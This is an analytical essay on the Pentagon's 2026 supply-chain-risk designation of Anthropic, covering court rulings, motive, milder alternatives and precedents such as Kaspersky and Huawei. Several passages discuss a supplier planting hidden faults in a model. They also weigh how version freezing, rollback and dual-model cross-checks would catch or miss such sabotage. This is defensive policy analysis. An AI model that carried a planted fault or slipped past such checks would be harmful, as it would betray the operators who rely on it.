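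Both judges quoted accurately, and much depends on what Hegseth and Trump meant when they said Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military. Judge Lin took it to mean pressure through the press, because the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. But Trump complained in the same sentence about having to obey Anthropic's "Terms of Service", which points to the contract. Most likely, both men were angry about the refusal and its publicity, and did not separate the two. Neither complaint expresses a fear of tampering, which the statute Judge Lin was applying required.

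### Threats and offers that did not fit the danger

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both the supply-chain label and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private companies to fill orders needed for national defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the label meant the Pentagon would stop using Claude because it was dangerous, while the Act would force Anthropic to keep supplying it because it was essential.

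A product can be both essential and a security risk. A country may depend on oil from a hostile neighbor and fear the neighbor for that reason. But compelling a supplier makes sense only if the buyer trusts what the supplier will deliver, and compulsion would have strengthened any motive the supplier had to tamper with a new version.

Accepting Hegseth's condition of "all lawful uses" would have completely settled a disagreement over terms, but it would not have stopped a company from hiding a fault in its next model. The government later acknowledged this, writing that Anthropic could alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". An assessor can ask of any ultimatum whether the concession the official demanded would have removed the danger the official described. If not, the official probably wanted the concession for some other reason.

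Michael's behavior after the designation raises a similar difficulty. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. He thanked Amodei for being fast, wrote "I think we are very close here", and said he was running out of time. Two days earlier, he had called Amodei's company a hostile party and an unacceptable national security threat.

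The email can be defended only if the danger came from the contract terms. In that case better terms would have reduced the danger, and a negotiator is entitled to keep trying for them. The defense fails if the danger was sabotage, because nobody who expected a supplier to sabotage a weapon would be close to signing with it.

The government's dealings over Mythos, a newer and more powerful Anthropic model, came later and are somewhat weaker evidence. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program that uses Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and helped national security customers without charge. On April 17 Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court file, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos,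 and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon and guards some of its most sensitive secrets.

Judge Lin asked at the July 30 hearing whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude. Harlow objected that the answer would be confidential and would concern events after the decision. When she suggested that later conduct can reveal earlier intent, he said he appreciated the point but was not authorized to answer that day. She wrote in her order that the government gave no evidence explaining why it would want such a partner.

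The stated security concern could still have been sincere. Different officials made the Mythos decisions, and using a model to search for software bugs exposes an agency to less harm than using it to pick targets. The White House may also have concluded that Mythos was too useful to refuse, whoever made it. In June the government restricted a later version over a different concern, so its trust was not complete. The cooperation is good evidence that the government as a whole did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur, but weaker evidence about what Hegseth believed in February.

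### What the Pentagon accepted from rivals

An official who sincerely worries about a danger should worry about it wherever it appears. In principle, Hegseth's January 9 memorandum treated AI developers alike by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the posts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. He said the Pentagon already reflected both in law and policy. In an angry message to employees about the deal, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had kept to its limits.

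Amodei was a competitor with a grievance, and Altman was describing his own contract, so neither is a neutral source. Judge Lin's order describes the deal only through Amodei's message. If Altman was right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to the two principles it would not accept from Anthropic. The difference would be who decides what those principles mean. The Pentagon and the courts interpret limits that restate the law, while Anthropic wanted its own limits to hold even if the law changed or turned out to allow more.

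That difference is real and justifies preferring OpenAI as a supplier. It does not support the claim about hidden sabotage, because OpenAI could plant a behavior in a new model just as easily as Anthropic could. So the Pentagon treated the two companies differently because of their contract positions, even though they posed the same technical danger described in the formal finding.

Harlow, for the government, told Judge Lin that the department has to rely on AI vendors to be forthright about the restrictions they install, and that Anthropic's conduct as a whole had destroyed its trust. A buyer may take a vendor's character into account. But Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that an actual saboteur would promise anything and then go ahead with the sabotage, and would be unlikely to start with a principled stand over the contract. A company's willingness to sign the clause is therefore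 weak evidence of whether it would tamper with a model.

### No chance to reply

Anthropic knew from February 24 that the Pentagon might label it a risk, but it did not learn the factual basis for the label until after it had sued. Judge Lin held that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law.

To win a due process claim over a damaged reputation, a company must also have lost something it had a legal right to. Lawyers call this combination "stigma plus". The classic example is a 1971 Supreme Court case about a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them liquor. Judge Lin found both elements here, because the government had officially named Anthropic an adversary and the company had lost the right to compete for federal work on equal terms.

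She then weighed that interest against the risk of error and the government's need for speed. The risk was high because the memo rested on a misunderstanding about access to Claude that Anthropic could have cleared up immediately. She accepted that real emergencies can justify acting first. For example, if a government warns a suspected terrorist group before freezing its money, the group will probably move the money.

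The Pentagon could not easily claim such an emergency. Hegseth warned Anthropic three days ahead, then announced the label publicly while allowing Claude to stay on military systems for up to six more months. If Anthropic had been waiting to do harm, this gave it the motive and the time. The 30 days that Section 4713 normally allows for a reply would have fitted easily within the phase-out.

Whether officials gave the supplier a hearing bears on their motive as well as on fairness. Officials who feared that a supplier could switch off their systems would want to know whether it could, and the supplier is an obvious party to ask. If they skipped the hearing, they may have already chosen the outcome and had no use for the answer.

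The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed that the process was unfair. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then gave it a fair opportunity to contest them. According to the National Law Review, the court accepted that the government needed to act quickly, so a hearing afterwards was enough. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket shows that the company told the court on June 4 that it had received the decision, and the label remained in force.

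Mondaq (2026) reported that the majority also treated the failure to follow the advance-notice procedure as harmless error, meaning a mistake that made no difference to the result. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's October 13 petition quotes the majority as reasoning that earlier process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

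This makes sense on the majority's own theory. If the risk lay in Anthropic training restrictions into Claude, the company could not have said anything to remove it, because it trains them in openly. In the California case, the question was whether Anthropic might secretly interfere, so the facts about access could have mattered a great deal. Judge Lin therefore refused to assume that Hegseth would have ignored them.

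A court can find a missing hearing harmless because the official would not have listened, but the same finding would help a challenger show that the outcome came before the reasons. The Pentagon's best answer is that it kept the label in June, when it knew all the facts about access. But by then it was defending the label in two courts, and officials in that position rarely conclude that they were wrong.

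### How much the signs prove together

Suspicious facts are easy to overcount. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking that pretext is as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The assessor then finds a sign that is three times as likely to appear when the stated reason is false as when it is true, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises them to 9 to 1, and a third such sign raises them to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent.

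The multiplication is valid only if each sign adds new evidence. If one cause produced all three signs, the second and third add none, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

Haste could explain many of the signs against the Pentagon. The United States went to war with Iran on February 28. An honest secretary in a hurry might announce first, get the memo from whoever knew the case, and skip the notice period. Because those facts may share one cause, an assessor should count them together as roughly one sign.

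The Defense Production Act threat and the March 4 email may also share a cause, since both suggest the Pentagon badly needed Claude. Haste does not explain either of them. The mismatch between the ultimatum and the alleged sabotage seems to have a separate cause, because neither haste nor need explains why a signature would resolve a fear of tampering.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Judges presume that officials act in good faith, which might correspond to 1 to 9 odds of bad faith rather than even odds. The numbers below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how often honest and dishonest officials leave such signs.

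| Starting view | One shared cause (×3) | Two separate causes (×9) | Three independent signs (×27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 (75%) | 9 to 1 (90%) | 27 to 1 (96%) |
| Good faith presumed, 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 (25%) | 1 to 1 (50%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |

Someone who presumes good faith and sees only haste should still believe the Pentagon, but someone who accepts three separate causes should doubt it.

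The estimate also has to include evidence of sincerity. During a war, the Pentagon spent seven months removing a product it valued, which is a lot to give up for show. If it was twice as likely to do this out of real fear as for a pretext, the removal halves the odds of pretext. The removal should probably count for less than that, because Hegseth had announced the decision as final and keeping Claude would have embarrassed him.

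On balance, the evidence is fairly strong that fear of sabotage did not motivate Hegseth in February. That does not settle what his motive was, and the two courts disagreed most directly on that question.

### Punishment for speech or a refused contract term

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people or companies for what they say. The two courts used nearly the same test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took seriously harmful action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the label was harmful, so the only dispute was whether the advocacy caused the label.

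Katsas relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it work through 2024 and 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after the talks broke down with Amodei's final refusal on February 26. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it "refused to agree to a contract term the Department deemed essential to national security". The government similarly argued in California that officials would have broken off negotiations after the public statements if speech had been the motive.

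Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from mostly the same dates. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, so the refusal alone could not explain a sudden loss of trust. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the quarrel reached the newspapers, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. She thought the talks continued because Michael was quietly working toward a deal while Hegseth and the president made a public example of the company. In her view, officials might well have signed a contract after the punishment, which would fit retaliation better than fear of a security risk.

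The timing cannot show whether the label was a response to Amodei's refusal or to his public criticism, because his February 26 statement contained both. Earlier events separate the two a little. The January essay was criticism without a final refusal, and no penalty followed. Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum then made accepting the clause the condition for avoiding the label, and he did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. This is the best evidence for the majority's view, and Judge Lin's reply, that Hegseth spoke amid heavy press coverage, only partly answers it.

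Her stronger evidence is the form and size of the response. A buyer who cannot get an essential term stops buying. It does not need to make every civilian agency stop too, require every military contractor to end all business with the company, or denounce the company's ideology. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority for the contractor ban and pointed to no evidence that such broad measures were necessary for security. The refused term explains why the Pentagon acted that week, but anger at Anthropic's public stance better explains how far the administration went.

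The rulings conflict partly because the courts reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 designation, which resembles an ordinary refusal to buy more closely than the others do. Judge Lin considered the president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation together, and the government agreed that she should. The burden of proof also mattered. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit found no causal link to the speech in the first place.

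The government also asked for the latitude that courts give it as an employer. Under the *Pickering* test, named for a 1968 case about a teacher, a public body may limit the speech of its employees, and sometimes its contractors, if its interest in running its operations outweighs their interest in speaking. Judge Lin held that the test did not apply because the government was using its power over the whole market, and that the government would have lost under the test anyway.

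Harlow reasonably argued that speech can be evidence of intent. If a contractor's chief executive announced that he would disable missiles he disapproved of, the Pentagon could act on the announcement without violating his rights. Amodei had made no such announcement, and in his February 26 statement he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. When Judge Lin asked Harlow whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, Harlow would not answer yes or no.

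Hegseth may also have had a motive that neither court fully described. He may have threatened the label mainly to make Anthropic sign, then carried out the threat so that other suppliers would take such threats seriously. This would fit the ultimatum, the Defense Production Act threat and the "very close" email better than either fear of a security risk or hatred of criticism does. Both statutes allow an exclusion when it is necessary to reduce supply-chain risk, and neither mentions improving the government's bargaining position. The majority did not address this problem directly, because it read "manipulate" in a way that closely connected the term Anthropic refused to the security risk.

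In October, Anthropic told the full D.C. Circuit that the panel had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation. The court had not granted a rehearing by late November, and even a rehearing might leave the question of motive open. Judge Henderson did not reach the speech claim in her dissent because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorize the label, and the full court could also rule on the statute alone.

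## Whether a milder measure would have met the risk

Both statutes allow an exclusion only if the secretary finds that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The requirement also helps an assessor judge motive, because an official who fears a particular danger can stop at the measure that removes it. If the response goes much further, the obvious other explanation is punishment. Hegseth signed the required finding on March 3, 2026, four days after he and President Trump had announced measures broader than either designation.

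Which measures are adequate depends on whether the danger is sabotage, unreliability or a disagreement over terms.

### From a new contract to a boycott

A government customer that distrusts a supplier can choose among measures that run roughly from mild to harsh:

| Measure | Risk it removes | Main cost | Use against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the contract | Disagreement; some unreliability | One side gives up a term it wanted | Talks continued until March 4 without a deal |
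| Technical safeguards | Much unreliability; some sabotage | Testing staff, a second supplier, older models | Fixed versions and testing already in place |
| Not renewing | Disagreement, once the term ends | A wait of up to 16 months | None |
| Ending the contract | Disagreement; the rest only if no contractor still supplies the model | Replacing the product | Pentagon contracts cancelled after the designation |
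| Suspension or debarment | All three, for most new federal work | Supplier loses its federal customers | None |
| Exclusion from national security systems | All three, in those systems | Contractors rebuild products; public label | Section 3252 designation, void since August 27 |
| Exclusion from all Pentagon work | All three, across the Pentagon | The same, on a larger scale | Section 4713 designation, in force in late November |
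| Ban across all agencies | Nothing more for the military | Civilian agencies lose the product | Announced February 27; agencies may not carry it out |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with the supplier | Nothing more for anyone | Supplier loses private customers | Announced February 27; void since August 27 |

This ranking by severity is rough, because debarment makes a company ineligible for new contracts across the executive branch and so covers more ground than Section 3252. It counts as milder because the company first learns the factual basis and can reply, and because the rules forbid agencies to use it as punishment. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology associations filed in the D.C. Circuit, argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred Anthropic without those protections. The government answered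 that it had neither debarred the company nor shut it out of its trade.

The government used the two harshest measures first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of Personnel Management and the Federal Housing Finance Agency were among the agencies that obeyed Trump's post. The danger described in the Michael memo was interference with military operations, which nobody could cause through a housing regulator's chatbot. The refusals at the CDC suggest that a civilian agency might have had its own reason to drop Claude, but it could have done so by itself.

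Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond the government's own purchases. Judge Lin called it a secondary boycott, which means pressuring a company through the businesses that deal with it. The government did not defend the ban in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and conceded that no statute supported it. It instead asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order it.

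She declined. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and in March the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it. The Pentagon could also enforce the order quietly, by passing over contractors that kept doing business with Anthropic. Several law firms had already sent alerts suggesting that clients reconsider their relationships with the company, so the order could do damage even without a legal basis.

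### Changing the terms

A compromise was at least plausible. Michael's main operational complaint was that an officer might have to call Anthropic for an exception. A clause letting the officer proceed in an emergency, and leaving any dispute for afterwards, would have removed most of the danger to the operation.

The Pentagon also seems to have accepted written limits from a competitor. On July 8 OpenAI published principles covering its existing defense work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. This is OpenAI's own account, and the contracts may let the government decide what those terms mean. Still, it suggests the Pentagon would tolerate some form of written prohibition.

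The Pentagon had a sensible reason not to bargain. An officer who uses several AI models would have to remember each one's private rules, and an exception for Anthropic would encourage other vendors to ask for theirs. In his January memorandum, Hegseth had settled on one clause for every contract. That policy meant the Pentagon might lose Claude, and Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that he had many other vendors to choose from. If he believed that, the natural next step was to buy from one of them.

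### Safeguards around the model

Contract terms do little about a bad new version or a sudden withdrawal. Engineers handle those problems by controlling when a model changes and by making it replaceable. Applied to Claude, the method has five steps:

1. **Fix the version.** The Pentagon keeps its own copy of the approved model, checks its fingerprint, and secures a contractual right to go on using it. Nothing the supplier does later changes that copy.
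2. **Test the replacement beside it.** When a new version arrives, testers who do not answer to the supplier run both versions on the same mission tasks and compare errors and refusals.
3. **Move over gradually.** The new version starts on work where mistakes are cheap, and staff record what it does.
4. **Keep a way back.** Rollback means restoring the previous version, along with the instructions and settings it worked with. Staff need to rehearse this, because an old model may not run properly inside software that has since changed.
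5. **Keep a second supplier ready.** Staff can send the same request to another company's model without rewriting the surrounding software.

The Pentagon already had the first step and much of the second. It could have frozen the installed version on March 2 simply by deciding to. In a March declaration that TechNet quotes, Michael wrote that the department was still working with counterintelligence and law enforcement officials to assess whether Anthropic's models contained technical exploits. A freeze would have kept any doubtful new version off the network until they finished.

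A frozen model falls behind newer ones. Judge Katsas remarked that AI changes completely within three months, and at that pace no one would want to freeze Claude for years. The loss is smaller over the few months that an investigation takes.

The Pentagon evidently lacked the fifth step, which takes longer to build. Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (March 2026) proposes designing military systems around that step, with the Anthropic dispute as its main example. They use "decision sovereignty" to mean that the state keeps control of which tasks go to which model, when versions change, what limits apply, what the system records and who approves an action.

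In their design, a commercial model only produces analysis, and government-owned software handles the rest. That software takes in a request, chooses a model and converts the answer into a standard format. It then checks the answer against the government's rules and passes it to a person with authority to act. It also logs the model, version and prompt, so that staff can trace a bad answer and go back to an earlier version. Because every model's answers arrive in the same format, the military can switch suppliers without rebuilding the systems that use them. If no approved model is available, the system drops to a reduced mode that planners defined in advance.

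Wei and Shu suggest testing a purchase by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The answer was probably no for at least some of Claude's work in February 2026, since the Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude.

Wei and Shu report no experiment testing their proposal, and they withhold the inner workings of the proprietary scheme on which they base the design. Shu is affiliated with an institute named after that scheme. The individual ideas are ordinary good practice in software and do not depend on the scheme, but the paper has no evidence about how fast or accurate such a system would be in combat, or what it would cost.

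Even if it worked perfectly, government software could not remove a refusal that a developer has trained into a model. It could only send the request to another model, which would not help if every good model refused. It also would not have settled the contract dispute, because Anthropic's prohibitions would still have applied whenever the software gave Claude a task.

A planted fault could also get through. Suppose the system sends every request to two models from different suppliers, and a person checks whenever their answers conflict. A fault that appears once in 10,000 requests should produce a conflict. But if the models also disagree for ordinary reasons on 5 requests in 100, the checkers will see about 500 ordinary conflicts for every one caused by the fault, which they would still have to recognize. Using two models works better against a plain refusal, because the second model can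 do the task.

Technical safeguards therefore fit the reliability risk best. They also limit sabotage, because the military can refuse a new version, but they cannot prove that a version has not been sabotaged.

### Ending the contract and the subcontractor problem

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a two-year term, but the Pentagon did not have to wait until the summer of 2027 for it to end. The government can usually end a contract just because it no longer wants the product, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move to another supplier.

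The Pentagon's best argument against merely ending its own agreements with Anthropic is that this would not have removed Claude. Pentagon users had reached Claude Gov through other companies' platforms since March 2025, and defense contractors had built Claude into their own products. Anthropic would have remained a subcontractor, supplying the same model through other companies, so any danger that lay in the model would have remained too.

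Judge Lin rejected this argument because the Michael memo never mentioned subcontractors, and so the concern could not have been a basis for the decision. She also thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with the concern, and cited one that bars contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a company the government has suspended, debarred or proposed for debarment.

Her first reason is strong. The second is weaker, because that rule applies only after the government has started a suspension or debarment, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. The ordinary commercial version of Claude might well qualify for the exemption.

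The government's own statements offer a better answer. The government had conceded that, under the Section 3252 designation, contractors could still use Claude Code to write military software. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department added that the Pentagon could forbid that too, but only by some other means. So the Pentagon believed it could direct its contractors' choice of tools without a Section 3252 designation. It could have told the companies that ran Claude on its networks to replace it, and negotiated the price and schedule contract by contract. This would have been slower and more expensive for the department, but would have avoided labelling anyone a threat.

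Section 4713 also lets an agency head limit an exclusion to a single purchase or a class of purchases, and withhold approval of a company as a subcontractor. Hegseth could have excluded Claude only from weapons and targeting systems, for example. TechNet pointed out that he applied the designation to all of Anthropic's products and to every Pentagon purchase.

### What the courts found about milder measures

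Judge Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had weighed the alternatives. In his determination, Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He also sent congressional committees six identical notices that omitted the discussion of alternatives Section 3252 requires. Michael later declared that the department had considered less restrictive means, but did not elaborate.

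She inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without doing the reasoning. She would not call the omission harmless, because Congress might have acted if he had briefed it properly.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the finding under Section 4713 that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had told the judges in May that Hegseth was legally required to look for such measures, according to Bloomberg Government. The company argued that being labeled a national security threat did it more damage than an ordinary contract termination would have. According to the National Law Review's summary of the opinion, the majority was skeptical because Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The majority also reasoned that the Pentagon would have stigmatized the company just as much by ending its contracts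 for the same stated security reasons.

That reasoning holds only if the Pentagon had to give those reasons. A department that ends a contract because it wants different terms does not have to accuse the supplier of anything. Termination also leaves other contractors free to keep using the product, so it is less intrusive than a risk label even if it hurts the supplier's reputation as much.

The valuation is mixed evidence. Judge Lin gave little weight to a similar argument because her own injunction had by then suspended the measures in her case. But that injunction never covered the Section 4713 designation, which stayed in effect, so Anthropic's growth is fair evidence that this designation alone did not cripple the company.

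The majority's other reason was stronger. It accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. The test under the statute is whether a milder measure is *reasonably* available, and a department at war has few people to spare for such a review. Information also moves between systems, so a summary written with an office tool can end up in a file that someone uses to choose a target.

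Two facts weaken the case for removing Claude entirely rather than reviewing its use system by system. The removal order already required Pentagon offices and contractors to find every use of Claude, which is the first half of such a review. The second half, judging how dangerous each use is, would have been harder. But the department's chief information officer could still exempt a program in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" if the program submitted a plan for managing the risk, so officials were prepared to judge at least some uses individually.

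The exclusion was also broader than the danger the majority described, which was that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". That danger applied to only a small part of what Claude did for the Pentagon and its suppliers. When Michael was asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said, according to Freedom Bunker, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". His answer left room for other uses, although the department had said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's models. If such uses are acceptable now, a limited exclusion was probably workable in March.

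In late November it was still unsettled whether the finding was lawful, because Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending. Even under the majority's broad definition of a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon's case is weakest on whether a milder measure would have met the risk. The Pentagon explained why a narrower exclusion would be inconvenient, but the documents from March do not show that anyone considered one.

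### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic said that more than 100 business customers contacted it before the March 26 injunction, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the military.

Anthropic forecast that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue, assuming every measure took effect. The government did not rebut this forecast. The projected defense losses are still relevant because the Section 4713 designation survives. The projected loss of several billion dollars probably depended more on the two bans that Judge Lin struck down.

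Anthropic still says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has awarded damages based on that estimate, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The same article reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, more than any company had raised in a listing before. Investors evidently did not think the surviving ban would ruin it.

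The removal order of early March gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors and gave contractors 180 days to certify in writing that they had complied. TechNet's members reported that in practice the Pentagon wanted them to start complying within days or weeks. Some had found no good substitute for Claude in parts of their work, and in some cases replacing it would take at least six months of development and training to reach the same level of security.

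Code was a particular difficulty because programmers had used Claude to write software already in finished products, and a company often could not tell which lines had come from the model. The associations were arguing for Anthropic and gave no dollar total for these costs, but the work they describe is what one would expect when a company has to remove a tool its programmers use every day.

According to Mondaq, a contractor had no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer gave it specific written direction. It did have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its own use of the product before bidding on a contract that carried the exclusion. The rules are unclear enough, according to the National Law Review, that some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely. That would have part of the effect of Hegseth's void ban without any order from him.

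The military took months to stop using Claude. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, and Mondaq gives September 30 as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all dealings with Anthropic. The department confirmed on October 5 that it had stopped using the company's models. Analysts therefore kept working with Claude for almost seven months after Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter it "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Any protection they had against a hostile supplier during that time came from the fixed version on their own network and the tests it had passed.

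## What labels on foreign suppliers were based on

Before it labelled Anthropic, the US government had used security labels mainly against Russian and Chinese companies. Officials had a great deal of evidence for some of those labels and almost none for others, and the companies that sued got very different results. The government issued the labels under several laws. Only one of them, an order against the Swiss software company Acronis, came under FASCSA, the act that contains Section 4713. The older cases still help in judging the Anthropic label, because officials usually had to decide whether a company was dangerous without proof that it had sabotaged anything.

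### Suppliers that a foreign state could compel

Kaspersky Lab is a cybersecurity company based in Moscow. On September 13, 2017, Acting Homeland Security Secretary Elaine Duke ordered most federal agencies to find its antivirus software on their computers and start removing it within 90 days. Fourteen agencies reported that they had it.

Duke's reasons appear in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Antivirus software must be able to read almost every file on a computer, and Kaspersky's automatically sent users' data to servers in Russia or accessible from there. Russian law allowed the FSB, the country's security service, to demand help from companies and intercept traffic on Russian networks. The company also needed licenses from the FSB, and its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had graduated from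 an institute sponsored by the KGB. US intelligence agencies had already concluded that Russia was attacking American systems. Russia could therefore have used the software to copy files or install malicious code, with or without the company's consent.

The evidence against Kaspersky concerned the company's access and its exposure to a hostile state, rather than an incident. Duke did not find that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. She wrote that the risks existed "regardless of whether Kaspersky-branded products already have been used" for malicious purposes. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) stressed that homeland security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system.

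Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the department in July 2017 offering information, and the department promised to be in touch. He next heard from it on the day of the order. The company then had a real chance to reply, with 45 days to respond, a one-week extension, and a meeting between its lawyers and officials on November 29. Duke confirmed the order on December 6 with a memorandum that included about 18 pages of responses to the company's arguments. The department had also commissioned a law professor's report on Russian law. Duke had seen classified evidence too, but she wrote that the unclassified evidence supported the order. Some agencies chose to remove the software early, but none had to begin until December 12.

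Congress then passed its own, broader ban. Kaspersky argued that this was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in November 2018. Judge David Tatel wrote for the court in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018) that Congress does not have to wait for threats "to cause empirically provable consequences". He also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the software and that everyone else could still buy it. He compared the ban to a customer taking its business elsewhere.

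The Kaspersky ruling gives only limited support to risk labels, because no judge decided whether the department's evidence justified Duke's order. The court used the congressional hearings as evidence of what lawmakers had been told, without deciding whether it was true. It dismissed the separate lawsuit over the order because Congress's ban would have kept Kaspersky out anyway.

Suspicion of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, goes back further. In October 2012 the House intelligence committee reported that Huawei "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence", according to *Huawei Technologies USA v. Federal Communications Commission* (Duncan, 2021). A law signed in December 2017 barred the Pentagon from buying Huawei's equipment, and in 2018 Congress extended the ban to all executive agencies and to contractors that used the equipment. In February 2020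 Amos Mazzant, a federal judge in Texas, upheld the wider ban against three constitutional challenges, according to Justia's *U.S. District Court Judge Rejects Huawei's Claims*.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications and distributes subsidies for phone and internet service, wanted to stop carriers from spending those subsidies on dangerous equipment. In November 2019 it issued its own provisional designations of Huawei and another Chinese manufacturer, ZTE, as national security threats, and it made both final on June 30, 2020.

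According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services, and Chinese courts do little to restrain the government. The commission noted that Huawei's founder had served as a director in the Chinese army. It also cited evidence from former employees that the company provided network services to what was believed to be an elite military hacking unit. It considered reports of security flaws in Huawei's equipment too, since spies can exploit such flaws even if they are accidental. The commission found its public evidence sufficient, though it also had classified evidence.

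ZTE had also broken American security law, though not through sabotage. According to the FCC's companion order, it had sent about $32 million of American goods to Iran in breach of the US embargo and had obstructed the Justice Department's investigation by lying or withholding information. ZTE replied that it had improved its export controls and cybersecurity. It did not contest the findings about its ties to the Chinese state, so the commission let them stand.

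Both companies could file comments before the designations became final. Huawei's comments were more than 170 pages long and included expert opinions on Chinese law. Huawei accused the commission of ignoring those experts, singling the company out, and prejudging the case under pressure from Congress. It then appealed to the full commission, which rejected the appeal in December 2020.

In June 2021 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the FCC's rule but did not decide whether Huawei deserved its label. It dismissed that part of the case as premature because Huawei had challenged only the provisional designation, according to Justia's *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021). The judges were uneasy about letting a communications regulator make security judgments, but accepted it partly because agencies with more expertise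 had contributed to those judgments. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, Michael's research office wrote the assessment itself.

### Labels that judges faulted

On January 14, 2021, in the last week of President Trump's first term, the Pentagon listed the smartphone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". The listing would have barred Americans from owning the company's shares. The Pentagon gave Xiaomi no warning, and the government explained the decision only after Xiaomi sued, in a two-page memo.

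The Pentagon's memo on Xiaomi cited two facts, both from the company's annual report. Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G and artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern warfare, and its chief executive, Lei Jun, had received a Chinese state award for "builders" of socialism. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed out that rival phones already had 5G and AI features. More than 500 entrepreneurs had won the award since 2004, including the heads of companies that made infant formula and chili sauce. The memo also misquoted the statute, and the government's lawyer could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state.

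Contreras acknowledged that judges owe the government extra deference on national security, but still blocked the label with a preliminary injunction. He worried that the Pentagon could use the same reasoning to list any Chinese company whose technology had a military use.

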